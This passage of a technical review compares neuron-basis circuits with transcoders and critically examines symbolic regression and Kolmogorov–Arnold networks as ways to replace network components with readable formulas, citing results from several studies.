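Replacing neurons with features is worth these drawbacks only if the neurons themselves aren't good enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons. Many used the output of an MLP block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits they found in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller.

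The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They measured the gap *m* between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, and calculated

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every node is at its average activation. With a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller, even though they could include error terms as nodes.

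Neurons also revealed intermediate steps, such as when the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used neurons related to Texas before answering Austin. An automatic search found 257 important neurons. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the answer as expected. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

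Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such copies made up 9% of one transcoder's dictionary but 64% of its feature activations. When they trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, most features that appeared both times were copies of neurons. Even in a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the original layer's 20,480 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

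They also built replacement models that kept only the most active neurons at each layer. These models did badly until the researchers trained a linear correction for each layer's output. With the correction, the neuron models had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence and standard transcoders aren't. But it shows that a replacement can reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately and still match the original model's predictions less closely.

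These results suggest that researchers can often find a small circuit without training a replacement for the model's layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip, and the transcoder would still need error terms. Using the model's own neurons requires no extra training and no error terms.

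Transcoder features represent specific, rare concepts better than the neurons of dense models do. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that responds most strongly to the phrase itself. They found such a transcoder feature for 75.6% of the phrases, but such a neuron for almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when strongly active, but less so at weaker activations. Language models did the scoring, so the study doesn't establish which units people would find easier to interpret.

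## Replacing components with formulas found by symbolic regression

A formula shows how a component's output depends on each input, whereas a circuit shows which neurons or features matter for a task but leaves the reader to work out what they compute together. Symbolic regression works best when a component takes few inputs and does a single job. Few parts of an ordinary network meet both conditions, so the best results come from networks that researchers designed to be rewritten as formulas.

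### From recorded data to a hybrid model

Tan and colleagues automate the conversion in SymTorch, which relies on PySR, an open-source search program. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on sample data and record the component's inputs and outputs.
2. Evolve formulas that predict the outputs from the inputs, with a separate search for each output.
3. Keep the formulas on the Pareto front.
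4. Choose one formula from the front.
5. Put it into the network in place of the component.
6. Retrain the remaining weights so that they adapt to the formula's errors.

The search treats each formula as a tree of operations. It starts with several separate populations, by default 31 with 27 formulas each. It repeatedly draws a random group from each population, usually picks the formula with the best combination of accuracy and simplicity, and alters a copy. The change might turn *x* · *x* into *x* · sin *x*, delete part of the tree, or swap branches with another formula. The search also occasionally simplifies formulas (*x* + *x* + *x* becomes 3*x*), tunes their constants, and copies good formulas between populations.

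The search can use only the operations the user allows. If a component has learned a sine but the user allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the result will be a polynomial such as *x* − *x*³/6, however long the search runs.

Retraining is optional. Like finetuning after pruning, it normally uses the true answers, so it can improve accuracy while moving the hybrid model further from the original.

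### Choosing a formula from the Pareto front

The user can pick any formula on the front, but most rely on an automatic score. For the *j*-th formula, in order of complexity, it is

score = −log(errorⱼ / errorⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score measures how sharply the error falls for each extra symbol. Suppose the front holds three formulas:

| Complexity | Error | Score |
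|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | – |
| 5 | 0.1 | log(10)/2 = 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.09 | log(1.11)/4 = 0.03 |

The middle formula wins. Its two extra symbols cut the error tenfold, while the next four barely reduce it.

PySR's default rule, according to its *API Reference*, picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Here the cutoff is 0.135, so the rule still picks the middle formula. Suppose the search also finds a formula with a complexity of 15 and an error of 0.01. Its score is 0.37, so choosing by score alone would still give the middle formula. But the cutoff drops to 0.015, and the default rule picks the new formula because no other meets it. The formula that a paper reports as its result may therefore depend on a software setting, so it's worth looking at the whole front.

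### Separating the forces between particles

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of inputs and operations. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) shrinks the search by training networks that split a problem into small parts. Suppose the target has the form *f*(*g*(*x*₁) + … + *g*(*x*₁₀₀)), with a billion candidate formulas for each of *f* and *g*. A search for the whole expression has to consider every pair, or 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already learned *f* and *g* as separate components, two searches of a billion candidates each are enough.

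Graph networks suit systems of interacting particles. One MLP, the edge model, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a vector called a message. The network adds up all the messages that reach a particle, and another MLP, the node model, turns the total into that particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle from all the others add up and the total determines its acceleration.

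The messages don't have to represent forces, though. When each message had 100 unrestricted components, the network could encode the forces in a complicated way, and the true forces explained almost none of the variation in the messages (R² of at most 0.036). When the researchers gave messages only as many components as the simulation had dimensions (two or three), R² rose to between 0.947 and 1.000. Penalizing large message values gave an R² of at least 0.977 in six of eight simulations, but almost zero in the two with electric charges.

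Short messages work because they limit how an accurate network can represent forces. With one neighbour, the node model has to turn one message into one force. With several, it has to turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces, which requires a linear function. If a message has as many components as a force, that function is reversible, so an accurate network's messages must be the forces, possibly rotated or stretched.

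For particles connected by springs, the search returned this formula for one message component:

0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y* − (0.60Δ*x* + 1.37Δ*y*)/*r* − 0.0025

Here Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, and *r* is the distance between them. Apart from small errors, the formula is a mixture of the horizontal and vertical forces from a spring with a natural length of 1. The coefficients 0.60 and 1.36 describe how the network happened to mix the two directions and have no physical meaning.

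Replacing components with formulas depends on knowing the right structure in advance. Without that structure, a formula search can give a different law for each sample of data, as happened with transformers trained on planetary orbits. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network splits the computation further, into learned functions that each have only one input.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. They trained a graph network to predict the density around each of 215,854 simulated halos, which are clumps of dark matter. Only one message component seemed to carry information. The formula they extracted adds up the masses of nearby halos, giving less weight to those farther away, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers had designed by hand.

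To test how well the formula generalized, they trained a new network on all but the densest 20% of halos, then repeated the search and found a formula of the same form. The table gives average errors.

| | Halos used in training | Densest halos, left out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula predicts dense halos better than the network does, so it describes the network badly there. The network's average error is 0.142 and the formula's is 0.089, so their outputs must differ by at least 0.053 on average. A reader of the formula would expect the network to generalize much better than it does. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the true densities instead of the network's outputs.

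### Force laws with SymTorch

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiment for four kinds of force. They added a new way to shorten messages, which gradually switches off the components that vary least during training. The table shows how many of the eight message components they examined gave a formula of the correct form, and how well the networks predicted accelerations.

| Messages | Correct formulas (of 8) | Error, 1/*r*² force | Error, springs |
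|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components, unrestricted | 4 | 24.1 | 0.24 |
| Two components from the start | 8 | 25.3 | 0.16 |
| Penalty on large values | 6 | 21.7 | 0.20 |
| Penalty on deviation from a bell curve | 4 | 57.8 | 7.29 |
| Reduced to two during training | 8 | 23.8 | 0.23 |

The unrestricted network predicted about as well as the one with reduced messages, but only half of its components gave correct formulas. Reducing the messages therefore made the network easier to convert with almost no loss of accuracy. The count of correct formulas is somewhat inflated, because it includes formulas that lack one direction of the force or contain a small extra constant.

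In one complete Pareto front, for the 1/*r*² force, the error fell from 0.0513 at a complexity of 14 to 0.0260 at 16, 0.0128 at 18 and 0.0125 at 20. The plain selection scores for the last three formulas are 0.34, 0.35 and 0.01, so the program chose the one with a complexity of 18, which has the correct form. Its score was only slightly higher than that of the formula with a complexity of 16, which had twice the error.

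Even a correct formula can mislead a reader about what a component does. Gravity depends on both particles' masses, but the formulas for the 1/*r* and 1/*r*² forces left out the mass of the particle being pulled. The edge model can output accelerations instead of forces without changing the network's predictions, and that mass cancels out of the acceleration, so the omission isn't a failure of the search. Someone who assumed that the edge model's messages were forces would conclude that the network had the physics wrong.

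Tan and colleagues also recovered solutions to three physics equations from networks trained on only ten data points each. Training penalized any violation of the governing equation, so the networks didn't learn the physics from those points alone. The networks could then supply 5,000 further points for the search. For heat spreading along a rod, the search found sin(3.144*x) · exp(−1.981*t), while the true solution is sin(3.142*x) · exp(−1.974*t). For a vibrating spring, it recovered the damping but missed a small shift in timing.

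### Equations for the Lorenz system

In the Lorenz experiment, the formulas did better than their network on new paths. The network's input at each moment was ten numbers, which were random mixtures of the system's three variables. A linear layer compressed the ten numbers to three, an MLP predicted how fast those three were changing, and another linear layer converted the result back. Symbolic regression replaced only the MLP, with one formula for each of its outputs.

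On the path used for training, the network's mean squared error was 8.2. Substituting the formulas raised it to 15.5, and retraining the linear layers lowered it to 12.5. These errors are small compared with a variance of about 8,600, so R² was above 0.998 in all three cases. A high R² is little help in choosing among models of a chaotic system, because small errors grow quickly.

The formulas produce the Lorenz system's characteristic two-lobed path, but they aren't the Lorenz equations in other coordinates. Two of the three formulas contain products of three variables, while the true equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates can't raise that number. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences from the true equations partly to the MLP's own errors, so the extra terms may describe the network faithfully. They could also be errors from the search, and a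 reader can't tell which from the formulas alone.

### Arithmetic in a small Llama model

SymTorch can also treat a whole model as one component. Tan and colleagues gave arithmetic questions to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and searched for formulas that reproduced its answers. For multiplication of two three-digit numbers, the chosen formula was

*x*₁ · (*x*₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin *x*₀))

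For 484 × 726, the formula gives about 351,219, while the correct answer is 351,384. The formula is ordinary multiplication plus a small correction that makes no obvious sense. The sine of a whole number changes almost at random from one number to the next, so the sine term probably fits scattered mistakes instead of describing a step in the model's calculation.

The correct formula was on the Pareto front for addition, multiplication and conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the program chose a longer one each time. The default selection rule may explain this, because it excludes any formula whose error is above a cutoff, regardless of its score. For example, if plain multiplication had an error of 1.0 and the longest formula had an error of 0.6, the cutoff would be 0.9 and the rule would exclude plain multiplication.

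A reader who saw only the correct formula would think the model never makes mistakes, because that formula describes the task. The longer formula is closer to what the model does, but a reader learns little from it except that the model makes mistakes.

The fourth task was to count the ones in a string of six binary digits. The correct formula wasn't on the front, and the chosen formula ignores the last two digits. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to proofs that transformers of limited precision can't count exactly, but those proofs concern strings of any length. There are only 64 possible strings in this task, so a checker could list the model's answer to each and see whether the last two digits affect it.

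### Formulas for a small region

When a single formula can't describe a whole model, symbolic regression can still find one that fits the model's outputs near a chosen input. Tan and colleagues compared this approach with LIME, a common method that fits a linear model near the input, on five inputs from each of eight datasets.

The local formulas usually followed the network much more closely than LIME did, but some still fit poorly. On the two datasets with numerical outputs, four of the ten formulas had a negative R² near the chosen input, compared with nine of LIME's ten linear models. A formula can also match the network at the chosen input but not at nearby ones. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the formula's probabilities were almost identical to the network's, but on slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, the two chose the same class only 5% of the time.

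### Replacing MLP layers in Qwen

The MLP blocks of a language model are much harder to convert because they have so many inputs. Each block in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct takes 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. Tan and colleagues first reduced the number of inputs and outputs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept 32 directions for the inputs and 8 for the outputs, so they could replace each block with 8 formulas, each with up to 32 variables.

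The experiment compared three changes to the same blocks: replacing them with formulas, keeping them but passing their inputs and outputs through the same reduction, and skipping them. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity from the original 10.8.

| Blocks changed | Formulas | Reduction only | Skipped | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
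| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

Replacing one block with formulas does little damage, but so does skipping the block entirely. Compared with skipping, the formulas prevent only 21% of the damage for one block and 33% for four. Tan and colleagues had picked the blocks that were easiest to replace, so the damage is small mostly because those blocks are dispensable.

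The paper's introduction says both that formulas consistently beat reduction alone and that the two perform almost equally well in most cases. The detailed results support the first claim better when several blocks change at once, since formulas are clearly ahead from four blocks onwards, although the two are almost equal for up to three. But this comparison favours formulas, because the researchers ranked the blocks by how well formulas replaced them. When they changed one block at a time, formulas did better than reduction alone in 14 of the 28 blocks and worse in the rest. In the second block, reduction alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and formulas raised it by 1,982.

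Formulas can outperform the original block, possibly because they were fitted to reduced inputs, while the block wasn't trained on such inputs and performs poorly on them. If so, the formulas' advantage would grow as more blocks are changed and distort one another's inputs.

The researchers also report that hybrids with up to seven replaced blocks are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but their figures support this only for up to four. With five, the hybrid has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.21), but the Llama model is 14% faster. These comparisons are rough because the two model families split text into different tokens, which affects perplexity.

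The experiment was meant to improve speed, and it did little for transparency. A reader could follow the arithmetic in each formula, but the variables are vector-space directions with no known meaning. The other 18 or more blocks and all the attention heads were unchanged.

### When the best-fitting component isn't the best replacement

Choosing formulas for each component separately can produce a poor hybrid model. When the ten easiest blocks in Qwen were replaced one at a time, the increases in perplexity on validation text added up to 4.9, but replacing all ten together raised perplexity by 19.7 on the test text. Errors accumulate, as they do with transcoders, because each set of formulas was fitted to the intact model's activations.

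In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) found a similar gap within a single model. They look for inputs that make a control system violate its safety requirements. Their test case is a magnet that a neural controller keeps floating at a set height. They train a network to predict how fast the magnet's state changes, convert the network into formulas, and use the formulas to simulate whole runs.

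The formula that best matched the rates of change had a complexity of 30, the highest in the comparison. In simulations of whole runs, a formula with a complexity of 23 came closer to the recorded data, because errors accumulate differently. If a formula's rate is always 0.01 per second too high, its simulated position is off by 1 after 100 seconds. A formula whose rate alternates each second between 0.02 too high and 0.02 too low is never off by more than 0.02 in position, although its rate errors are twice as large.

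Kötz and colleagues therefore choose the formula with the lowest error over whole runs. The runs were recorded from the real system, so this criterion selects for accuracy rather than fidelity to the network. The team also rejects formulas that leave out the control input, because they would be useless for finding dangerous inputs.

When the formulas predict that an input will cause a violation, the researchers always test it on the real system. If no violation occurs, they add the run to the training data and start again. For two of three requirements, they found real violations within four rounds in all ten attempts. In one case, the formulas predicted a safety score of −2.13 and the real system scored −2.01, where any negative score is a violation. A checker can use a hybrid or symbolic model in the same way to decide what to test. An error in the formulas may then waste a test, but it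 can't lead to a false report of a violation. It can still cause the search to miss a violation, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the system is safe.

### Graph Symbolic Distillation

Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, convert entire graph networks into formulas and measure how much accuracy they lose by using shorter ones. Their method first searches for a suitable network layout for predicting a property of a molecule or material. It then replaces each learned function with a sum of a few symbolic terms and refits all the coefficients to the property's true values. To find the terms, it uses TorchSISSO rather than PySR. TorchSISSO builds a large pool of candidate terms and selects a few.

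Symbolic terms alone often fit poorly, so some versions add linear corrections. The table compares versions that correct every function with versions that have fewer corrections. Complexity is the number of coefficients and linear terms that remain after pruning.

| Property | Corrections | Complexity | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap of a solar-cell crystal | all functions | 397 | 0.0027 eV |
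| | worst-fitted function only | 304 | 0.0049 eV |
| Binding of molecules to metal surfaces | all functions | 1,912 | 0.23 eV |
| | all functions, with a penalty on size | 801 | 0.27 eV |
| Energy of dissolving molecules in water | all functions | 219 | 1.40 kcal/mol |
| | worst-fitted function only | 220 | 1.16 kcal/mol |

The effect of simplification on accuracy varies widely. For the crystal, removing 23% of the terms raised the error by 82%. For binding to metal surfaces, removing 58% raised it by 17%. For dissolving molecules, the version with fewer corrections was more accurate and equally complex once pruned, probably because the extra corrections had fitted noise in a dataset of only 642 molecules. These are errors against the true values, so they measure accuracy, although Yao and colleagues describe them as predictive fidelity.

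A formula with several hundred terms is too long to take in at a glance, so a further step keeps only a few building blocks, called motifs. One motif might take the lowest score among each atom's neighbours and average the results over all atoms. For binding to metal surfaces, cutting the formula to two motifs raised the error over the whole dataset from 0.21 to 0.66 eV. With 30 motifs, the error was about 0.47 eV. Symbolic regression on averaged features, without any network, reached 0.69 eV with four terms, so a formula short enough to read easily lost most of the network's advantage.

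Nested operations can make even a short formula hard to read, so Yao and colleagues prefer to add up separate motifs. This makes the formula longer, but a reader can see what each motif contributes.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the two-motif formula with a molecule that binds to rhodium at three points. The formula predicts a binding energy of −0.90 eV, close to the reference value of −0.97 eV, while direct symbolic regression gives −0.01 eV. This example is unusually favourable to the formula, which beat direct regression on 64% of the 88 cases with three or more binding points but only 49% of the 471 cases with two. They also use the formula to suggest how the arrangement of surface atoms affects binding. These suggestions may be worth testing in the laboratory, but they are weak evidence about what the network learned, because the formula's error is three times that of the longer version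 it came from.

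## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the conversion of their edges into formulas

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), every learned component takes only one input, so a person can plot it as a curve and try to match it with a short formula. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed these networks mainly for scientific problems where the answer may be a formula. The trained KAN is the original model, and the version with formulas is the simplified one. The method doesn't explain an ordinary network that is already in use.

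### Edges that carry curves

An ordinary neuron applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. A KAN applies a learned curve to each input first, and then only adds:

*y*ⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the output of node *i*, and φⱼᵢ is the learned function on the connection, or edge, from *i* to *j*. The shape of a KAN lists the number of nodes in each layer. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, with a separate function on each of its 15 edges.

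Each edge function combines a fixed smooth curve *b* with a spline, which joins short polynomial pieces on a grid:

φ(*x*) = *w*₁ *b*(*x*) + *w*₂ Σₘ *c*ₘ *B*ₘ(*x*)

Each *B*ₘ is a bump that covers only part of the input range, and training adjusts the heights *c*ₘ and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. With ten grid intervals and cubic pieces, an edge has 15 adjustable numbers, while an edge in an ordinary network has one.

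The design comes from a theorem that Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s: any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and functions of one variable. But those functions can be jagged or even fractal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee readable curves. Liu and colleagues add more layers in the hope that smooth curves will then be enough. Even multiplication takes some work to recognize, because their KAN computes *xy* from the identity 2*xy* = (*x* + *y*)² − (*x*² + *y*²). Later versions include nodes that multiply.

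### From a trained KAN to a formula

The preprint of the same paper, *KAN* (2024), works through one example of the whole conversion. A user has data generated by exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²) but doesn't know the formula, and starts with a [2, 5, 1] KAN.

1. **Train with a sparsity penalty.** The penalty adds up the size of every edge function, meaning its average absolute output. It also includes each layer's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is an edge's share of the layer's total size. Two edges of sizes 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total as edges of 0.9 and 0.1, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of 0.33. The entropy term therefore favours a few large edges over many medium ones.
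2. **Prune weak nodes.** The program keeps a hidden node only if its largest incoming edge and its largest outgoing edge both have a size above 0.01. Here it removes four of the five hidden nodes, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] KAN with three edges.
3. **Fit a formula to each edge.** The user recognizes the curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, or asks the program for suggestions. The program then fits *a* · *g*(*bx* + *c*) + *d* to each edge, where *g* is the chosen function. It tries many values of *b* and *c* and finds *a* and *d* by linear regression.
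4. **Retrain the constants.** Only 12 numbers remain, four for each edge. If the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the user has found the formula.

The result is 1.0 · exp(1.0*y*² + 1.0 sin(3.14*x*)). *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) repeated the pruning step with separate software and also reached a [2, 1, 1] network, which had 51 parameters and a typical error of 0.003.

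As with hybrid models, retraining on the true answers can reduce fidelity. That doesn't matter here, because an exact formula exists and the KAN had nearly learned it.

### Why the conversion fails

A KAN can be accurate and still have edges that match no short formula. One cause is too few layers. Liu and colleagues fitted a function that squares its four inputs, takes sines of sums of the squares, and then applies an exponential. A KAN with three layers of edges learned smooth curves, while one with two layers had a higher error and learned rapidly oscillating curves on some edges.

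The problem can also occur when the network's shape is right. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) trained a KAN on sin(*x*)/*x* for inputs from 1 to 15. It had two edges and a node that multiplied their outputs, so one edge could learn sin *x* and the other 1/*x*. The network was accurate, but its symbolic fidelity was 0% because neither edge matched a short formula. Training did not favor the readable solution, because the edges could also learn sin(*x*) · *h*(*x*) and 1/(*x* · *h*(*x*)), whose product is still sin(*x*)/*x* for any function *h* that is never zero.

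The usual procedure also converts each edge separately. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, point out that several functions often fit one curve almost equally well. Between −1 and 1, for example, the best straight line accounts for 99.8% of the variation in sin(x). Changing the random seed or spline grid can therefore change the formula produced from the same data.

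A small error on one edge may grow in later layers. Suppose the formulas for the sine and the square make their sum 0.1 too high. At *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1, the exponential gives 8.17 instead of 7.39. At *x* = −0.5 and *y* = 0, it gives 0.41 instead of 0.37, an error one twentieth as large. How well a formula fits a single edge therefore doesn't show how much its errors affect the output. *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that the best constants for each edge may not be the best for the combined formula, so its method simplifies the combined formula and fits the constants again.

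Sovrano and colleagues test each candidate function inside the network by putting it on an edge, briefly retraining the whole network, recording the error on validation data, and undoing the change. After trying all the candidates, they keep the best one and move to the next edge. A network with 30 edges, 10 candidates and 50 training steps per trial would need 15,000 steps, so they also developed a faster version that learns which candidates to prefer during training.

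Testing candidates in the network lowered the median test error on formulas from physics by up to 99.8% across different training settings, but the standard method was run without its optional preference for simple functions. The selection rule also rewards accuracy rather than fidelity to the KAN, so a formula that corrects one of the KAN's mistakes ranks above one that reproduces it.

### Input ranges and Shapley values

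Pruning can remove the wrong nodes before the search for formulas begins, because an edge's measured size depends on the inputs used. Suppose two hidden nodes contribute *h* + 1 and 1 − *h* to the output. For *h* between −1 and 1, both contributions have an average size of 1. If the data cover only 0 to 1, the average sizes are 1.5 and 0.5, although both contributions still vary by the same amount.

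Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, found such changes in trained KANs. They propose scoring nodes by their Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. They add a layer's nodes one at a time and record how much each changes the network's average output. A node's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders or, in wide layers, over a random sample of orders.

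The table shows scores for two of the five hidden nodes in KANs trained to multiply two numbers between −1 and 1.

| Inputs used for scoring | Standard score, node 1 | Standard score, node 2 | Shapley score, node 1 | Shapley score, node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

Changing the range reverses the order of the two nodes under the standard score but not under the Shapley score. When the scores were computed from only part of the range, standard pruning led to the formula −0.01*x*₂ + 0.01 exp(*x*₁) plus a constant, which barely depends on the inputs. Pruning by Shapley value led to *x*₁*x*₂ plus a small constant. For two of the four test functions, including exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²), both methods kept the same node and found the same formula. Fan and colleagues converted only one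 network per function because a person has to choose the formulas.

They call the Shapley score shift-invariant, but their definition doesn't guarantee this. In a KAN with one hidden layer, the output is the sum of the hidden nodes' contributions, so a node's Shapley value is its average contribution. For the nodes that contribute *h* + 1 and 1 − *h*, this gives the same misleading scores as the average size. A node that contributes −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half would score zero, although removing it could make the network much less accurate. The evidence for stable rankings is therefore only experimental and comes from four small test functions. A score based on the variance of a node's contribution would at least ignore constant offsets.

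### Measuring symbolic fidelity

Bagrow and Bongard define symbolic fidelity as the share of a KAN's active edges that a short formula can match. They count an edge as active if the variance of its output is more than 1% of the variance of the sum it feeds into.

The measure depends on a tolerance ε and a length budget *J*. An edge φ passes if some formula *s* with at most *J* building blocks satisfies

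root-mean-square difference between φ and *s* ≤ ε × standard deviation of φ

This is the same as requiring an R² of at least 1 − ε². A tolerance of 0.01 requires an R² of at least 0.9999, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires at least 0.99. In tests on real-world data, the building blocks were *x*, *x*² and sin *x*, which the program could stretch, shift and add together. The program compares the curves only on values that reach the edge when the network processes its training data.

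The tolerance strongly affects which formulas are accepted. For an edge that has learned a sine on inputs from −1 to 1, a straight line is accepted at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.01.

The test for symbolic fidelity also never puts the formulas into the network or compares the outputs, so it doesn't measure fidelity in the usual sense. A network can score 100% without having learned anything. In one test, KANs without a hidden layer had to learn 2 sin *x* cos *y*, which such networks can't express. Bagrow and Bongard's method switched off every edge function, so the networks could output only a constant. Their symbolic fidelity was 100% by convention, because they had no active edges that could fail the test.

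### S2KAN's gates and training objective

Bagrow and Bongard's method, the softly symbolified KAN (S2KAN), makes formulas available during training. Each edge function is a sum of candidate terms, such as *x*, *x*², log *x*, and sine and cosine waves, plus an ordinary spline in case those terms aren't enough. Every term, including the spline, has a gate that can switch it off.

Since training can't easily adjust an on-off switch, each gate takes random values from 0 to 1 during training, including exactly 0 and 1. The network learns how likely each gate is to be open. After training, it keeps the terms whose gates have more than a 50% chance of being open.

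The objective follows the idea of minimum description length, which is to minimize the bits needed to describe a model and its errors together. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm stable, training minimizes

½ log(MSE) + β *k* log(*n*) / (2*n*)

where *k* is the expected number of parameters in use, *n* is the number of training examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With 659 examples and β = 1, an extra term is worth keeping only if it lowers the mean squared error by about 1%. A spline counts as 15 parameters, so it has to lower the error by about 14%. Bagrow and Bongard describe the objective as motivated by description length, because it doesn't calculate an exact code length.

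### Results on real-world data

The October 2026 version of the study compares S2KAN with ordinary KANs on four datasets. The table gives medians over 30 training runs for each method. The strict test of symbolic fidelity allows one building block and a tolerance of 0.01, and the loose test allows three building blocks and a tolerance of 0.1.

| Dataset | Model | R² on test data | Active functions | Parameters | Symbolic fidelity, strict | Symbolic fidelity, loose |
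|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | KAN | 0.915 | 448 | 6,720 | 0% | 83% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 61 | 76 | 78% | 94% |
| Airfoil noise | KAN | 0.911 | 30 | 450 | 11% | 60% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 26 | 104 | 22% | 91% |
| Power plant output | KAN | 0.932 | 25 | 375 | 0% | 75% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 16 | 37 | 36% | 93% |
| Superconductor temperature | KAN | 0.696 | 30 | 450 | 0% | 34% |
| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 16 | 61 | 19% | 66% |

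S2KAN lost a little accuracy on two datasets and gained a little on the others, with far fewer parameters. But the difference in size is partly due to the choice of baseline. Bagrow and Bongard neither penalized the ordinary KANs for size nor pruned them, so 448 is the number of edges in a full [13, 32, 1] network. Liu and colleagues' workflow might have removed many of those edges. S2KAN also has an advantage in the test of symbolic fidelity, because its list of terms includes the building blocks that the test uses.

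S2KAN also made fewer implausible predictions. Concrete normally gets stronger as it cures, but the ordinary KAN predicted that strength would drop by more than 1 megapascal at some age for 63.5% of 181 recipes. S2KAN did so for 8.8%, although its typical error on test data was larger (5.27 against 4.90 megapascals). S2KAN predicted temperatures below absolute zero for 2.7% of superconductors, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary KAN. The two methods used different training objectives, so these results don't show that the formulas caused the improvement.

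Bagrow and Bongard trained the two kinds of network separately and didn't measure how often their predictions agreed. The results for concrete strength show why an S2KAN is a poor guide to an ordinary KAN trained on the same data. In the S2KAN, predicted strength rises with age, but in the KAN it doesn't for most recipes.

Readers can also misread the formulas. In one S2KAN, the hidden node with the greatest effect on how concrete's predicted strength changes with age combines the logarithm of age with sine and cosine waves. It accounts for 14.2 of the 24.7 megapascals that the network predicts the concrete will gain between day 3 and day 365. Over this range the waves only help to bend the curve, and they don't mean that strength rises and falls periodically. After day 365, nothing in the formula keeps the predicted strength from falling.

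### Loss of chaotic behaviour

Stronger compression can preserve a network's short-term predictions but change the long-run behavior it predicts. Bagrow and Bongard trained networks to predict the next state of a simulated ecosystem with plants, herbivores and carnivores. The ecosystem is chaotic, so almost identical starting states drift apart. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they do so, and a positive value indicates chaos. The table gives medians over ten runs, with symbolic fidelity for up to three building blocks and a tolerance of 0.01.

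| Model | Parameters | One-step error (×10⁻⁵) | Lyapunov exponent | Symbolic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True system | – | – | 0.0081 | – |
| Ordinary KAN | 405 | 5.0 | 0.0067 | 88% |
| S2KAN, no penalty | 289 | 5.1 | 0.0069 | 96% |
| S2KAN, β = 0.1 | 178 | 8.8 | 0.0066 | 94% |
| S2KAN, β = 1 | 88 | 27.1 | 0.00001 | 100% |

The version with β = 1 had the highest symbolic fidelity, but its one-step error was about five times that of the ordinary KAN, and the typical model was no longer chaotic. A person who read its formulas would conclude that the ecosystem settles into regular behaviour. Three of the ten ordinary KANs also failed to show chaos.

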